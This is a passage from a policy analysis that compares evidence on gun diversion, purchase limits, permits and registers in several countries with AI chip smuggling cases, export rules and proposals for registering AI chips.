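Of all the traffickers whose backgrounds agents described, 37 percent had no known criminal activity and only 27 percent had a felony conviction. Many of them could therefore have passed a background check themselves. The 39.5 percent figure covers only ATF's cases, though, and may overstate the role of straw purchases in the wider market. A trace leads agents to the first buyer, so they are more likely to find a straw purchaser than someone who sold the gun privately years later.

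### Reporting and limiting bulk purchases

Traffickers often need more than one gun, so officials can look for multiple purchases. A dealer who sells one customer two or more handguns within five business days must report the sale to ATF. In 2023, ATF traced 411,207 crime guns to a buyer, and 39,094 of them (9.5 percent) came from such a multiple sale. The share was 7.7 percent in 2017 and peaked at 10 percent in 2021. The number of crime guns from multiple sales doubled between 2017 and 2023, mostly because ATF traced more guns to a buyer.

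We can't judge how risky bulk purchases are from these percentages without knowing what share of all handguns dealers sell this way. The percentages also don't show whether reporting reduces diversion. The customer still leaves with the guns, and any benefit depends on an investigator following up. The duty is also easy to avoid because it applies to each dealer separately, so someone who buys one pistol at each of four shops triggers no report.

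In 1993, Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month. The state police ran the background checks, so they could see a customer's purchases at every shop in the state and refuse a second sale that month. A trafficker who wanted ten pistols in a month now needed ten straw purchasers.

*Effects of Limiting Handgun Purchases on Interstate Transfer of Firearms* (Weil and Knox, 1996) measured the law's effect on diversion, not on deaths. It covered guns that police recovered in New York, New Jersey and three New England states and traced to dealers in the Southeast. Virginia dealers sold 35 percent of those bought before the law, but only 16 percent of those bought after it. Boston's later traces, described above, show a similar shift.

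The main dispute is whether traffickers obtained fewer guns or just bought them elsewhere. If 35 of every 100 southeastern guns came from Virginia and traffickers replaced 19 of those with guns from Georgia, Virginia's share would fall to 16 percent and the total wouldn't change. If they replaced none, a fall to the same share would mean that only about 12 guns came from Virginia and the total fell to 77. Shares alone can't show which happened. At best, the number of guns from the region fell by about 23 percent, much less than the fall in Virginia's share suggests. Virginia repealed the limit in 2012 and adopted a similar one in 2020.

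### Permits to purchase

Some states require a permit to buy a handgun. Applicants usually deal with the police or a sheriff, often give fingerprints, and sometimes have to take a safety course. A permit still doesn't identify the hidden buyer, but it may deter straw purchasers by making the favour slower and more frightening. The girlfriend in the example might lie to a shop assistant but not go to a police station to be fingerprinted.

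Missouri's repeal of its permit law in August 2007 offers evidence on diversion. Webster and other researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the share of Missouri's crime guns sold by in-state dealers then rose from just over half to about 70 percent, and that the share recovered soon after sale roughly doubled. Police in Illinois and Iowa, which still required permits, recovered 133 Missouri-sold guns in 2006 and 182 in 2012, while their total recoveries fell slightly.

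The national rise in gun sales is a poor explanation, because average time-to-crime rose slightly across the country while Missouri's crime guns were getting newer. The repeal also ended background checks on private handgun sales, which is a harder problem because the study can't separate the effect of ending those checks from the effect of ending the permit requirement.

Maryland made the opposite change in October 2013, when it began requiring handgun buyers to get a licence, with fingerprints and training. *The Initial Impact of Maryland's Firearm Safety Act of 2013* (Crifasi and colleagues, 2017) used an interrupted time series to study diversion in Baltimore. It estimated that the number of handguns sold in Maryland that police took from someone other than the buyer within a year of sale fell by more than three-quarters. In a survey of men on parole or probation in Baltimore, also reported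 in the paper, about two in five said that guns had become harder to get.

That effect is probably too large to credit to the licence alone. Buyers rushed to purchase handguns before the deadline, so fewer new ones were sold afterwards and fewer were available to divert. Baltimore's policing also changed sharply after the unrest of April 2015, near the end of the study. Homicides in the city rose from 211 in 2014 to more than 340 in 2015, even though diversion seems to have fallen.

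Connecticut's permit law, adopted in 1995, is the most famous of the three, but the main studies of it measured deaths. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other states chosen to match Connecticut's gun homicide rate before the law. The estimated effect in year t is:

effect(t) = Connecticut's rate(t) − Σ wⱼ × state j's rate(t)

The weights wⱼ add up to one. Over the first ten years, Connecticut had 40 percent fewer gun homicides than its synthetic control. Critics point out that Rhode Island received more than 70 percent of the weight, so the result depends heavily on one small state. McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the data to 2017 and estimated a 28 percent reduction. They also estimated that Missouri's repeal raised gun homicide by 47 percent, about twice an earlier estimate.

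The Missouri and Maryland studies matter more for chips than the better-known Connecticut study. They suggest that putting the visible buyer through a more demanding process reduces quick diversion, even when nobody identifies the hidden buyer. However, the evidence comes from two states that changed several rules at once, and Webster co-wrote both sets of studies, so an independent replication would be useful.

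### What chip smugglers told their suppliers

Prosecutors have begun to describe chip smuggling in terms used for gun trafficking. A criminal complaint against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, alleges that smugglers obtained Nvidia chips through "straw purchasers and intermediaries", according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The purchasers allegedly said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no export licence was needed. Gong has pleaded not guilty.

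In the same investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Over about eight months, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China.

The Wire China used court papers to reconstruct what Hsu told his supplier, the computer maker Lenovo. For his first order, 60 circuit boards that each hold up to eight H100s, he named an end user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from Lenovo's warehouse in North Carolina to New York. They then flew to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. For a second order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong firm called Fortune Global wired him $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the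 same amount as a deposit. BIS agents stopped the first shipment from this order in Atlanta.

Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part. Lenovo calls the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and paperwork. That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). A supplier could have asked how such a company would pay for $55.6 million of hardware.

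In the second case, the buyer's name alone should have raised questions. Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners and two other men used it to send 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with fake contracts and false destinations, and received $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, of ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. The group found Chinese customers before placing orders through Janford and another American company, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2025).

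Brian Raymond, who allegedly supplied Janford, is one of the defendants. If he already knew why an estate agent wanted 400 AI chips, requiring him to ask would have achieved nothing. Whoever sold him the chips would have had to ask, so sellers need to check their customers' customers as well.

Earthmade Computer was harder to spot because selling servers was its normal business. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces that Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, was arrested in October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the indictment describes false documents naming permissible users and destinations. In one transaction, Lui allegedly sent 27 servers worth $7.6 million from Los Angeles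 to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months, although shipping companies normally charge to move servers rather than buy them.

| Buyer | What it told suppliers or officials | What someone could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (guilty plea) | End users were in the United States and Thailand | Its assets, where the deposit came from, and whether the named users had ordered anything |
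| Janford Realtor (alleged) | False destinations, backed by fake contracts | Whether it had any business that needed AI chips |
| Earthmade (alleged) | Permissible users and destinations | Whether the named users existed and had received the servers, and why shipping companies were paying |

### Checking a chip buyer more thoroughly

A gun dealer expects an answer to a background check within minutes, but a chip seller with a $55 million order can screen the buyer much more thoroughly, spending several weeks and thousands of dollars. Banks call this kind of screening "know your customer" checks. One export rule already includes them. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some sales to China of chips such as the H200 case by case, if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

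Tracing ownership means following a buyer's shareholders up to the ultimate parent company. American rules already require a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance from May 2026. A seller that checks only the customer's address could therefore break the law.

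But owners can hide behind other people. Fortune Global's only registered owner is an individual, Wang Lei. *The Wire China* found that somebody had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. A search of the company register would have missed this connection, even though the evidence was online. So the quality of an ownership check depends a good deal on who does it and how motivated they are to investigate.

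Another check is to compare the declared use with the buyer's line of business. This would have caught Janford but not Earthmade, and a smuggler can defeat it by giving the next shell company a more plausible name and a website about cloud computing.

A data centre is harder to fake. It needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, so the roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy would have needed about ten megawatts. A seller can ask which site can supply that power, call the building's operator to confirm the lease, and deliver the servers there itself instead of letting the buyer's courier collect them. Each step forces a smuggler to involve another person or produce another forgery.

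Checking that a buyer has room for the chips it orders does not catch a company that has a real data centre and diverts some of the chips. A cloud company with room for 10,000 chips can order that many, install 6,000 and send 4,000 to China. The alleged Supermicro scheme relied on a real company to place the orders. A buyer could also show the same empty hall to three sellers and order enough chips from each to fill it. The sellers would not notice unless they compared orders.

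Tracing a buyer's funds might be the best check on shell companies, because a company with no assets has to get the money from someone else. But a seller sees only the last payment. Lenovo received a deposit from Hao Global, while Hao Global's bank could see that the matching sum had arrived from Hong Kong two days earlier. Sellers could require large buyers to show where their funds came from, though a buyer willing to forge a contract may also forge a bank statement.

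These checks don't work if the seller would rather not find out who the real buyer is. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers in another case failed its checks and received no chips from it. If so, Nvidia's screening worked, but one seller's refusal does little if the buyer can go to another. Chip sellers have no equivalent of Virginia's state police, who could see a customer's purchases at every gun shop.

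Honest buyers will also fail some checks, since new cloud companies often have short histories and complicated ownership. Suppose 20 of 1,000 buyers are fronts, and screening flags 80 percent of them along with 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 16 fronts and 49 honest companies, so about three in four flagged buyers would be innocent. The same error rates in gun sales would mean turning away huge numbers of lawful customers. A chip seller would have only 65 buyers to examine more closely, which is manageable as long as a flag leads to more questions and not an automatic refusal.

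### Renting chips instead of buying them

These checks all concern who receives the hardware, but a company can use AI chips without receiving any. A developer in Beijing can rent several thousand chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. The Malaysian company still owns the chips and keeps them in the declared building, so an ownership register and a location check would both be accurate without showing who used the chips. Remote use has no real equivalent with guns, since whoever fires a gun has to hold it.

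BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

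The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The duty also applies if a data centre that bought chips for other customers later transfers them for this use. Data centres that already supplied such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

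"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network as if they were one.

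The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. This requirement may do more against shell companies than the part about renting. Hsu avoided needing a licence by naming a Thai company as the end user. Under the new rule, he would have to apply for one, and BIS could investigate the Thai company before any chips left the country. His first story, about an American end user, would still work, because a domestic sale needs no export licence.

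The rental limit will be hard to enforce for the same reason that background checks miss straw purchasers. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director, and the data centre's operator would see a Singaporean customer. The developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, 3,500 in total, and stay below the threshold at each site. Splitting the chips up this way would make it much harder to train one large model, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it would matter less for running existing models.

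The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, so deliberately ignoring obvious signs is no defense, but a supplier who was honestly deceived has not broken this rule. A cloud company can find out the truth more easily than a chip seller because it has a continuing relationship with its customers and knows how many chips each one uses, for how long, and which account pays the monthly bill.

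## Whether registers of gun owners reduce diversion

Buyers are screened before a sale, but one who passes can transfer the item to someone else the same day. A register is meant to deter this by keeping the recorded holder answerable for the item after the sale.

### How a register could deter diversion

Suppose a licensed owner buys ten pistols and sells them to a gang over the following year. Police recover one and trace it to him. In much of the United States, he can say that he sold it to a stranger at a gun show, and police have no record to check this against. If his state had a register and required him to record every transfer, he would be admitting to an illegal sale, because the register would still list him as the holder. His only other explanation would be that he lost the gun and didn't report it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that he knew what the buyer wanted it for.

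A seller's risk of being caught rises with the number of guns he diverts. If police eventually recover one diverted gun in ten, someone who diverts a single pistol has a 10 percent chance of being questioned about it. For ten pistols, the chance that police recover at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, and for thirty it is 96 percent. Regular suppliers should therefore have much more to fear from a register than someone who sells one gun to a relative.

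This works only if the register is complete and current. An owner can sell an unlisted gun without creating a mismatch. If owners have months to record a sale, the person listed may be a previous holder who sold the gun legally.

Owners must also have a duty to report losses, or those who divert guns can simply claim they were stolen. In California, which keeps central records of gun sales, Laqueur and colleagues found that owners had already reported 6 to 8 percent of recovered crime guns as stolen. For the rest, police had no theft report that would excuse the last recorded owner, though some of those owners still had the gun themselves and others had probably failed to report a real theft. A trafficker can file a false report, but someone who reports losing five pistols in three years starts to look suspicious.

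Finally, somebody has to compare recovered guns with the register and visit the people whose records don't match, because otherwise the owner in the example runs no risk.

The duty to register a gun also has to fall on its last lawful holder, because a criminal can't be expected to register it himself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register a gun he held illegally, because registering it would have incriminated him. Congress responded by requiring makers, importers and people who transfer machine guns and similar weapons to register them.

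### The 2001 comparison of American cities

*Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws* (Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, 2001) is the most direct study of registers and diversion. It used data from a federal programme in which cities submitted all the crime guns they recovered for tracing. It grouped 25 cities by their states' gun laws and compared the share of crime guns first sold by dealers in the same state. A high share suggests that criminals can get guns from local shops fairly easily.

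| State law | Cities | Average share first sold in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Both licensing of buyers and registration | 5 | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 50 percentage points, and Webster and colleagues found that the other differences they could measure explained little of it. But the study can't show how much registration contributes, because it has no separate group for cities that had only registration. The middle group combines them with cities that had only licensing.

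Most of the difference appears only when a state has both laws. The share is 11.5 points lower in states with one law than in states with neither, and a further 39 points lower in states with both. Webster told Time that the study had found "only marginal benefit to having one restriction", and pointed to Maryland and California, which then required registration but not licensing.

One explanation is that the two laws reinforce each other. Licensing makes a straw purchaser deal with the police before the sale, and registration keeps the purchaser accountable afterward. Another is that states that pass both laws also differ in other ways, such as having fewer guns or stricter policing. Five cities are too few to separate these explanations, and the study compared different places at one time rather than following any state through a change in its law.

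Later evidence from Maryland weakly supports the 2001 finding that registration without licensing achieves little. The state already registered handgun sales when it began licensing handgun buyers in 2013. Quick diversion then appeared to fall sharply, though other changes probably account for part of the drop. If registration alone had been deterring straw purchasers well, licensing would have had little further effect.

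As with Virginia's limit on handgun purchases, a lower share of local guns doesn't show whether criminals ended up with fewer guns. In a city where 84 of every 100 crime guns are local, the share would fall to a third if only eight local guns remained and nothing replaced the others, leaving 24 guns. The share could also fall to a third if guns from other states replaced every missing local gun, which would keep the total at 100.

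The study found signs that out-of-state guns replaced in-state ones. Cities had a lower share of in-state guns when more of the nearby population lived in a neighbouring state with neither law, as one would expect if buyers crossed the border. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states*, which uses more recent traces, reports that California had 106 gun laws in 2017, the most of any state, and was still the destination of at least 100 crime guns from each of 22 other states. California's size explains some of this, but a state register does not cover a gun first sold in Nevada.

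### What reviews of the research say

The second edition of the research organisation RAND's review of American gun policy studies, published in 2020, found "only inconclusive evidence" on the effects of rules for reporting, recording and registering gun sales (RAND, *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, 2020). The fifth and final scheduled edition, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND's announcement of that edition (2026) reported more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but no new finding on registration. Napoletano (2026) summarises the edition's main ratings in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* and lists none for registration.

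"Inconclusive" is RAND's lowest rating, below limited, moderate and supportive. It means the studies are too weak or too contradictory to show an effect in either direction. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* points out that inadequate evidence doesn't mean a policy has no effect. *Violence*, from the Community Guide, a US collection of public health reviews, similarly called for more high-quality research on registration and licensing.

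RAND also looks mainly at outcomes such as suicide, violent crime and mass shootings, not diversion, so the rating is weaker evidence about tracking than it seems.

### Canada's long-gun register

Canada has registered handguns since 1934. In 1995 it passed a law that extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns and required every gun owner to have a licence. Registration of these long guns began in December 1998, and owners had until 2003 to register them.

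The Canadian government told Parliament in 1995 that the programme would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million. In December 2002 the Auditor General reported that the cost would pass C$1 billion by 2004–05. A follow-up in 2006 put the net cost up to March 2005 at C$946 million, or roughly C$135 for each of the approximately seven million long guns on the register. This somewhat overstates the cost of registration, because the same programme also licensed about two million people.

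Several things drove up the cost. Some provinces refused to administer the law, so the federal government had to do the work. Officials kept changing the rules and forms, which meant changing the computer system too. Applicants made far more mistakes than the designers had expected, and staff had to correct them. The government also waived or cut fees to persuade reluctant owners to register, which removed the income that was supposed to pay for the programme. Most of the money went on building the system and enrolling guns that people already owned. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which took over the programme in 2006, later estimated that dropping long guns would save only a few million dollars a year.

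The 2006 audit also found that the agency didn't know how many of its records were wrong or incomplete. This is a serious weakness for deterrence, because police can't tell from a mismatch whether the owner has sold a gun illegally or the record is wrong through no fault of the owner. If police find enough such errors, they will stop investigating mismatches.

Police forces defended the register as a tool they used constantly, and by 2010 they were querying the national firearms database more than ten thousand times a day. Critics pointed out that most of these queries ran automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address for some other reason. Knowing there may be a rifle in the house is useful to an officer, but the number of searches doesn't show how many diverted guns the register helped to find.

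Canada's Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012 and ordered the destruction of its records. Quebec sued to keep the data on its residents, lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court in 2015, and opened a provincial register in 2018. Since 2022 Canadian shops have again had to keep their own records of long-gun sales, so most of the country now has something close to the American system.

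Researchers disagree about whether the 1995 law reduced homicides. Blais, Gagné and Linteau (2011) studied homicides from 1974 to 2004 and linked the law to a fall in gun killings. Langmann (2012), in *Canadian Firearms Legislation and Effects on Homicide 1974 to 2008*, applied three statistical methods and found no significant benefit from the 1995 law or earlier gun laws. McPhedran and Mauser (2013), in *Lethal Firearm-Related Violence Against Canadian Women*, looked only at female victims and also found no effect.

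Gun homicide in Canada had been falling for years before the law. Estimates of the law's effect therefore depend on what each researcher thinks would have happened without it, and reasonable models differ. Owners also had until 2003 to register their guns, so Blais and colleagues had barely two years of data on a full register. Their estimate mostly reflects licensing, the publicity around the law and an incomplete register.

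All three studies counted deaths, so they don't show whether fewer guns passed from lawful owners to criminals. Comparing guns traced in Canada before and after 2012 might have settled the question, but police there traced recovered guns unevenly, and the destroyed records would have been one of the best sources for the comparison.

### New Zealand's register

New Zealand is now building a gun register too, more cheaply and more slowly. It has licensed gun owners for decades, but it had no record of who held which ordinary rifles and shotguns until its register opened on 24 June 2023. Inside Government reported that owners have up to five years to enter their guns, which they can do online for free.

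Certain events, which the law calls activating circumstances, oblige a licence holder to enrol before the final deadline. Buying or selling a gun is one such event. Buying ammunition became another in June 2025, according to the Firearms Safety Authority (2025), which ran the register at the time. The ammunition rule brings in hunters who already have all the guns they want. The government extended dealers' deadline for entering all their stock to June 2027.

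| Date | Licence holders enrolled | Guns entered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | close to 10% of about 235,000 | more than 100,000 |
| May 2025 | 81,400 | – |
| June 2026 | 138,115 of 219,955 (63%) | 683,435 |
| July 2026 | – | 703,894 |

The first row comes from RNZ's *100,000 guns put on Firearms Registry* (2024), the third from New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026), and the last from the Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026).

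About 120 licence holders enrolled each day between January 2024 and May 2025, and about 135 a day after that. The ammunition rule therefore didn't cause a rush, although it may have offset a slowdown as the keenest owners finished enrolling. Enrolling everyone by June 2028 would take about 112 a day, so the schedule is realistic unless the remaining owners are much less willing than the rest, which they may well be.

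New Zealand Police expect the register to hold 1.1 million guns by the deadline. That is roughly the number of licence holders multiplied by five, the average number of guns per enrolled owner. This calculation assumes that late enrollers own as many guns on average as early ones, and that both groups declare all their guns.

That second assumption matters most for diversion. Owners list their own guns, and nobody else has a full list to check against. A licence holder who sold four rifles to a gang in 2022 can enrol the remaining six, and he will look like a law-abiding owner of six rifles. If police recovered one of the four, they might trace it to him through a dealer's old sales book. But they can use the register itself to detect diversion only if the owner declared the gun before it left his hands. Until mid-2028, the absence of a record also proves little, because many owners don't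 have to enrol their guns yet.

Evidence on diversion is correspondingly thin. The campaign group Gun Control NZ (2025) says that licensed owners have been a major source of guns found at crime scenes, and that a register discourages them from diverting guns because police can trace the guns back to them. It cites surveillance of a gun diverter who said he was "just waiting for the [2023] election bro", apparently hoping that a new government would scrap the register. This suggests that at least one supplier was worried, but it doesn't show how many others were or whether they stopped.

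A police officer told RNZ (2026) that the register lets police see who is supposed to have the guns that turn up in other illegal activity, and that it allows new charges against people who break its rules. Such charges are how the register works against diversion, but their number would be a poor measure of it. A better measure would be the yearly share of recovered guns that a licence holder had declared and then failed to account for. Officials publicise enrolment totals, which don't show that share.

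The register remains in place, although Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun law, had campaigned on abolishing it. In June 2024 her government ordered a Ministry of Justice review to weigh the register's effect on public safety against its costs, according to Scoop's *Government Commences Firearms Registry Review*. The review, published in May 2025, supported the register. New Zealand Police (2025) summarised it as finding that the requirements on owners were necessary and that the system met government standards for protecting personal information, but that officials could report monitoring data better.

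McKee replied that the review was supposed to establish a clear evidence base on safety, cost and the burden on owners, and that it had "failed to deliver", according to the Otago Daily Times' *External review finds firearms registry keeping NZers safe*. Gun Control NZ called this sour grapes, since McKee had set the terms of the review. But McKee has a point about the evidence, because only about a third of licence holders had enrolled when the review appeared. Reviewers could judge whether the design was sensible, but hardly whether diversion had fallen. The low enrolment would also have made it difficult to show that the register had failed.

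New Zealand's registry has modest running costs. The NZ Herald reports an estimate of NZ$8.5 million a year, or about NZ$12 for each gun registered by July 2026. That figure will fall below NZ$8 if the total reaches 1.1 million guns. New Zealand started with an existing list of licence holders and an online form, while Canada had to license its owners and register their guns at almost the same time, largely on paper.

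A new Arms Act took effect in September 2026 and moved the register from the police to an independent regulator, according to New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026). The regulator may no longer add information that regulations don't require, and the Act creates eight new offences, some of them aimed at guns entering the black market, as New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026) explains. The Act also lets a gunsmith keep a pistol or restricted firearm for 21 days, up from seven, without immediately recording the transfer, according to New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026). This is a sensible concession to gunsmiths, but it means the register can list an owner who doesn't have the gun for up to three weeks, and a crooked gunsmith could exploit that gap.

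### Australia's national register

Australia's states and territories agreed to register all guns in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Each kept its own register, and the eight systems don't share information well. When a gun crosses a state border, police on the other side may have trouble seeing its record, or the record may be out of date.

In December 2023, a year after an ambush in Queensland killed two police officers and a neighbour, Australia's governments agreed to build a single national register. The federal government committed about A$161 million over four years, and the register is due by mid-2028. After the attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025, political leaders promised to speed up the work. The register is therefore too new to have produced evidence on diversion, and Australia still depends on its state registers until the national one is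 finished.

The largest of these states, New South Wales, had 1,147,988 registered guns at the end of 2025 and 1,160,186 by 5 April 2026, according to Sporting Shooter's *NSW Firearms Registry data reveals for full horror of Minns' gun laws*. The magazine presents the increase as an embarrassment for a government that had promised to get guns off the streets. The figure covers guns in lawful hands, and it would rise if owners bought more guns or registered ones they had been hiding.

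In 2016, Australia's criminal intelligence agency estimated that the country had more than 260,000 illicit guns, nearly all of them long guns. Many were guns that owners had neither registered nor handed in after the 1996 reforms, so twenty years later nobody could trace them to a recorded holder.

### How many owners register guns they already have

A shop can register a new gun when it sells it, but registering a gun that someone already owns depends on the owner coming forward. Two American states found that many owners don't come forward.

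After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, Connecticut and New York banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles that they classed as assault weapons. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it. Connecticut received about 50,000 applications by its deadline at the end of 2013. New York kept its figures secret until a court case forced their release in 2015. They showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons.

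Nobody knew how many rifles should have been registered, because neither Connecticut nor New York had counted them before. The *Hartford Courant* reported in 2014 that, by even the most conservative estimates, Connecticut had well over 50,000 unregistered rifles, and perhaps as many as 350,000. The usual figure for New York, about a million assault weapons, came from the gun industry.

| Registration order | Registered | Estimated total | Implied compliance |
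|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2013 | about 50,000 rifles | well above 100,000, perhaps 400,000 | well below 50%, perhaps 12.5% |
| New York, 2013 | 44,485 weapons | about 1 million | about 4% |

The estimates of the total are based on sales and production data, and they are shaky. Manufacturers know how many rifles they shipped to a state's distributors, but not how many left with owners who moved. The legal definition of an assault weapon depended on features such as a pistol grip, so an owner could also keep a rifle lawfully by modifying it to fall outside the definition. Others sold theirs to dealers or stored them in another state. Simply dividing registered guns by estimated guns would count all of these people as disobeying the law. The industry that supplied New York's estimate also opposed the law and had some interest in a high number.

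Compliance was still poor on any plausible estimate. Even if New York had only 200,000 such weapons, a fifth of the industry estimate, fewer than one in four would have been registered. Many owners said they feared a list would lead to confiscation, an objection covered in a later section.

New Zealand's much higher figure, 63 percent, is the share of known licence holders who have enrolled, two years before the deadline. The number of licence holders is reliable because the state issued the licences. The number of guns they own is as uncertain as it was in Connecticut, so a register could include every licence holder and still miss many guns.

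### When registers work and when they fail

The American register of machine guns is probably the best case for registration, because registered machine guns turn up in very few crimes. Civilians have been unable to register newly made ones since May 1986, so the lawful stock is fixed. ATF must approve each transfer before the gun changes hands, and buyers submit fingerprints and a photograph. A registered gun can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

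Registration isn't the only reason that few registered machine guns reach criminals. People who have spent that much on a collector's item rarely want to sell it to a gang, and an ordinary pistol serves most criminals just as well. The register also doesn't stop criminals from getting automatic fire, because a cheap part known as a switch turns some common pistols into machine guns. Strict control over registered guns pushed demand towards these unregistered devices. ATF counted 5,454 conversion devices recovered between 2017 and 2021, almost seven times as many as in the previous five years.

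An official must approve a machine gun transfer before it happens, so an unrecorded transfer is immediately a crime. Canada, by contrast, tried to register millions of cheap long guns that had circulated freely for generations, many of them owned by people who resented registration. Most of its money went to registering these existing guns. A register that starts at the factory avoids nearly all of that work, which is one reason to expect an easier start for AI chips than for rifles.

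Removals from a register need to be checked as carefully as additions. In the 1990s, some Australian dealers recorded working pistols as deactivated, meaning permanently unable to fire. This removed the pistols from the register, so the dealers could sell them without anyone looking for them. An inspector who had asked to see the supposedly deactivated pistols would have found the fraud quickly.

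Even a well-kept register is less effective when criminals can get guns from another country. Canada has required handgun registration for over ninety years, yet most of the crime handguns whose origin Toronto's police can establish come from the United States. The register may have discouraged Canadian owners from selling to criminals, but criminals could still get handguns from the United States, a few hours' drive away.

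A register's effect also depends on whether people expect it to last. Owners who think the next government will delete the records have little reason to enrol, and traffickers who think so have some reason to wait. Canada deleted its long-gun records nine years after the final deadline for registration. Owners in New Zealand have seen a minister try to do the same before the register was half full.

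## What a register of AI chips would record

A gun register needs little more than a serial number and the name of whoever holds the gun. An AI chip may belong to one company, sit in another company's building and run computations for a third. Anyone designing a chip register has to decide whether to record the owner, the operator of the building, the user or some combination of them, and who must report this information.

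### The main proposals

Convergence Analysis, the research group behind Cheng's 2024 report, proposed a register run by BIS. Chip makers would register every high-end chip they produced, and owners would report each transfer. Registration by the makers looked easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so BIS would need only two or three companies to comply.

Getting reports of transfers between two foreign companies would be much harder. The United States' "foreign direct product rule" applies its export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS could use the rule to demand transfer reports and cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis thought this would require expanding the rule drastically, and that allies would probably object.

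*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a register for a different purpose: letting countries check whether others are obeying agreed limits on training large AI models. Inspectors would examine the activity logs of randomly chosen chips. They would need a complete list to choose from, so an international consortium would keep a directory of who owns each chip. The consortium would monitor chip factories and follow each wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, through cutting and packaging. The last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing on the way.

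Gaps matter more in Shavit's scheme than in a register for export controls. BIS would still benefit from a register that covered 90 percent of chips, but a country that hid the other 10 percent could use them to train a forbidden model.

A non-profit organisation that chip makers and cloud companies join could also keep an international register. Governments that wouldn't send BIS a list of their companies' chips might agree to let a neutral organisation hold it. But a non-profit can't fine anyone, so it would depend on chip makers refusing to supply companies that didn't report.

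Some recent proposals make chip tracking part of a wider agreement to limit AI development. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would have countries move every cluster more powerful than about 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. A register for such a treaty has to cover Chinese chips as well as American ones, so it needs China's cooperation, unlike a register for export controls.

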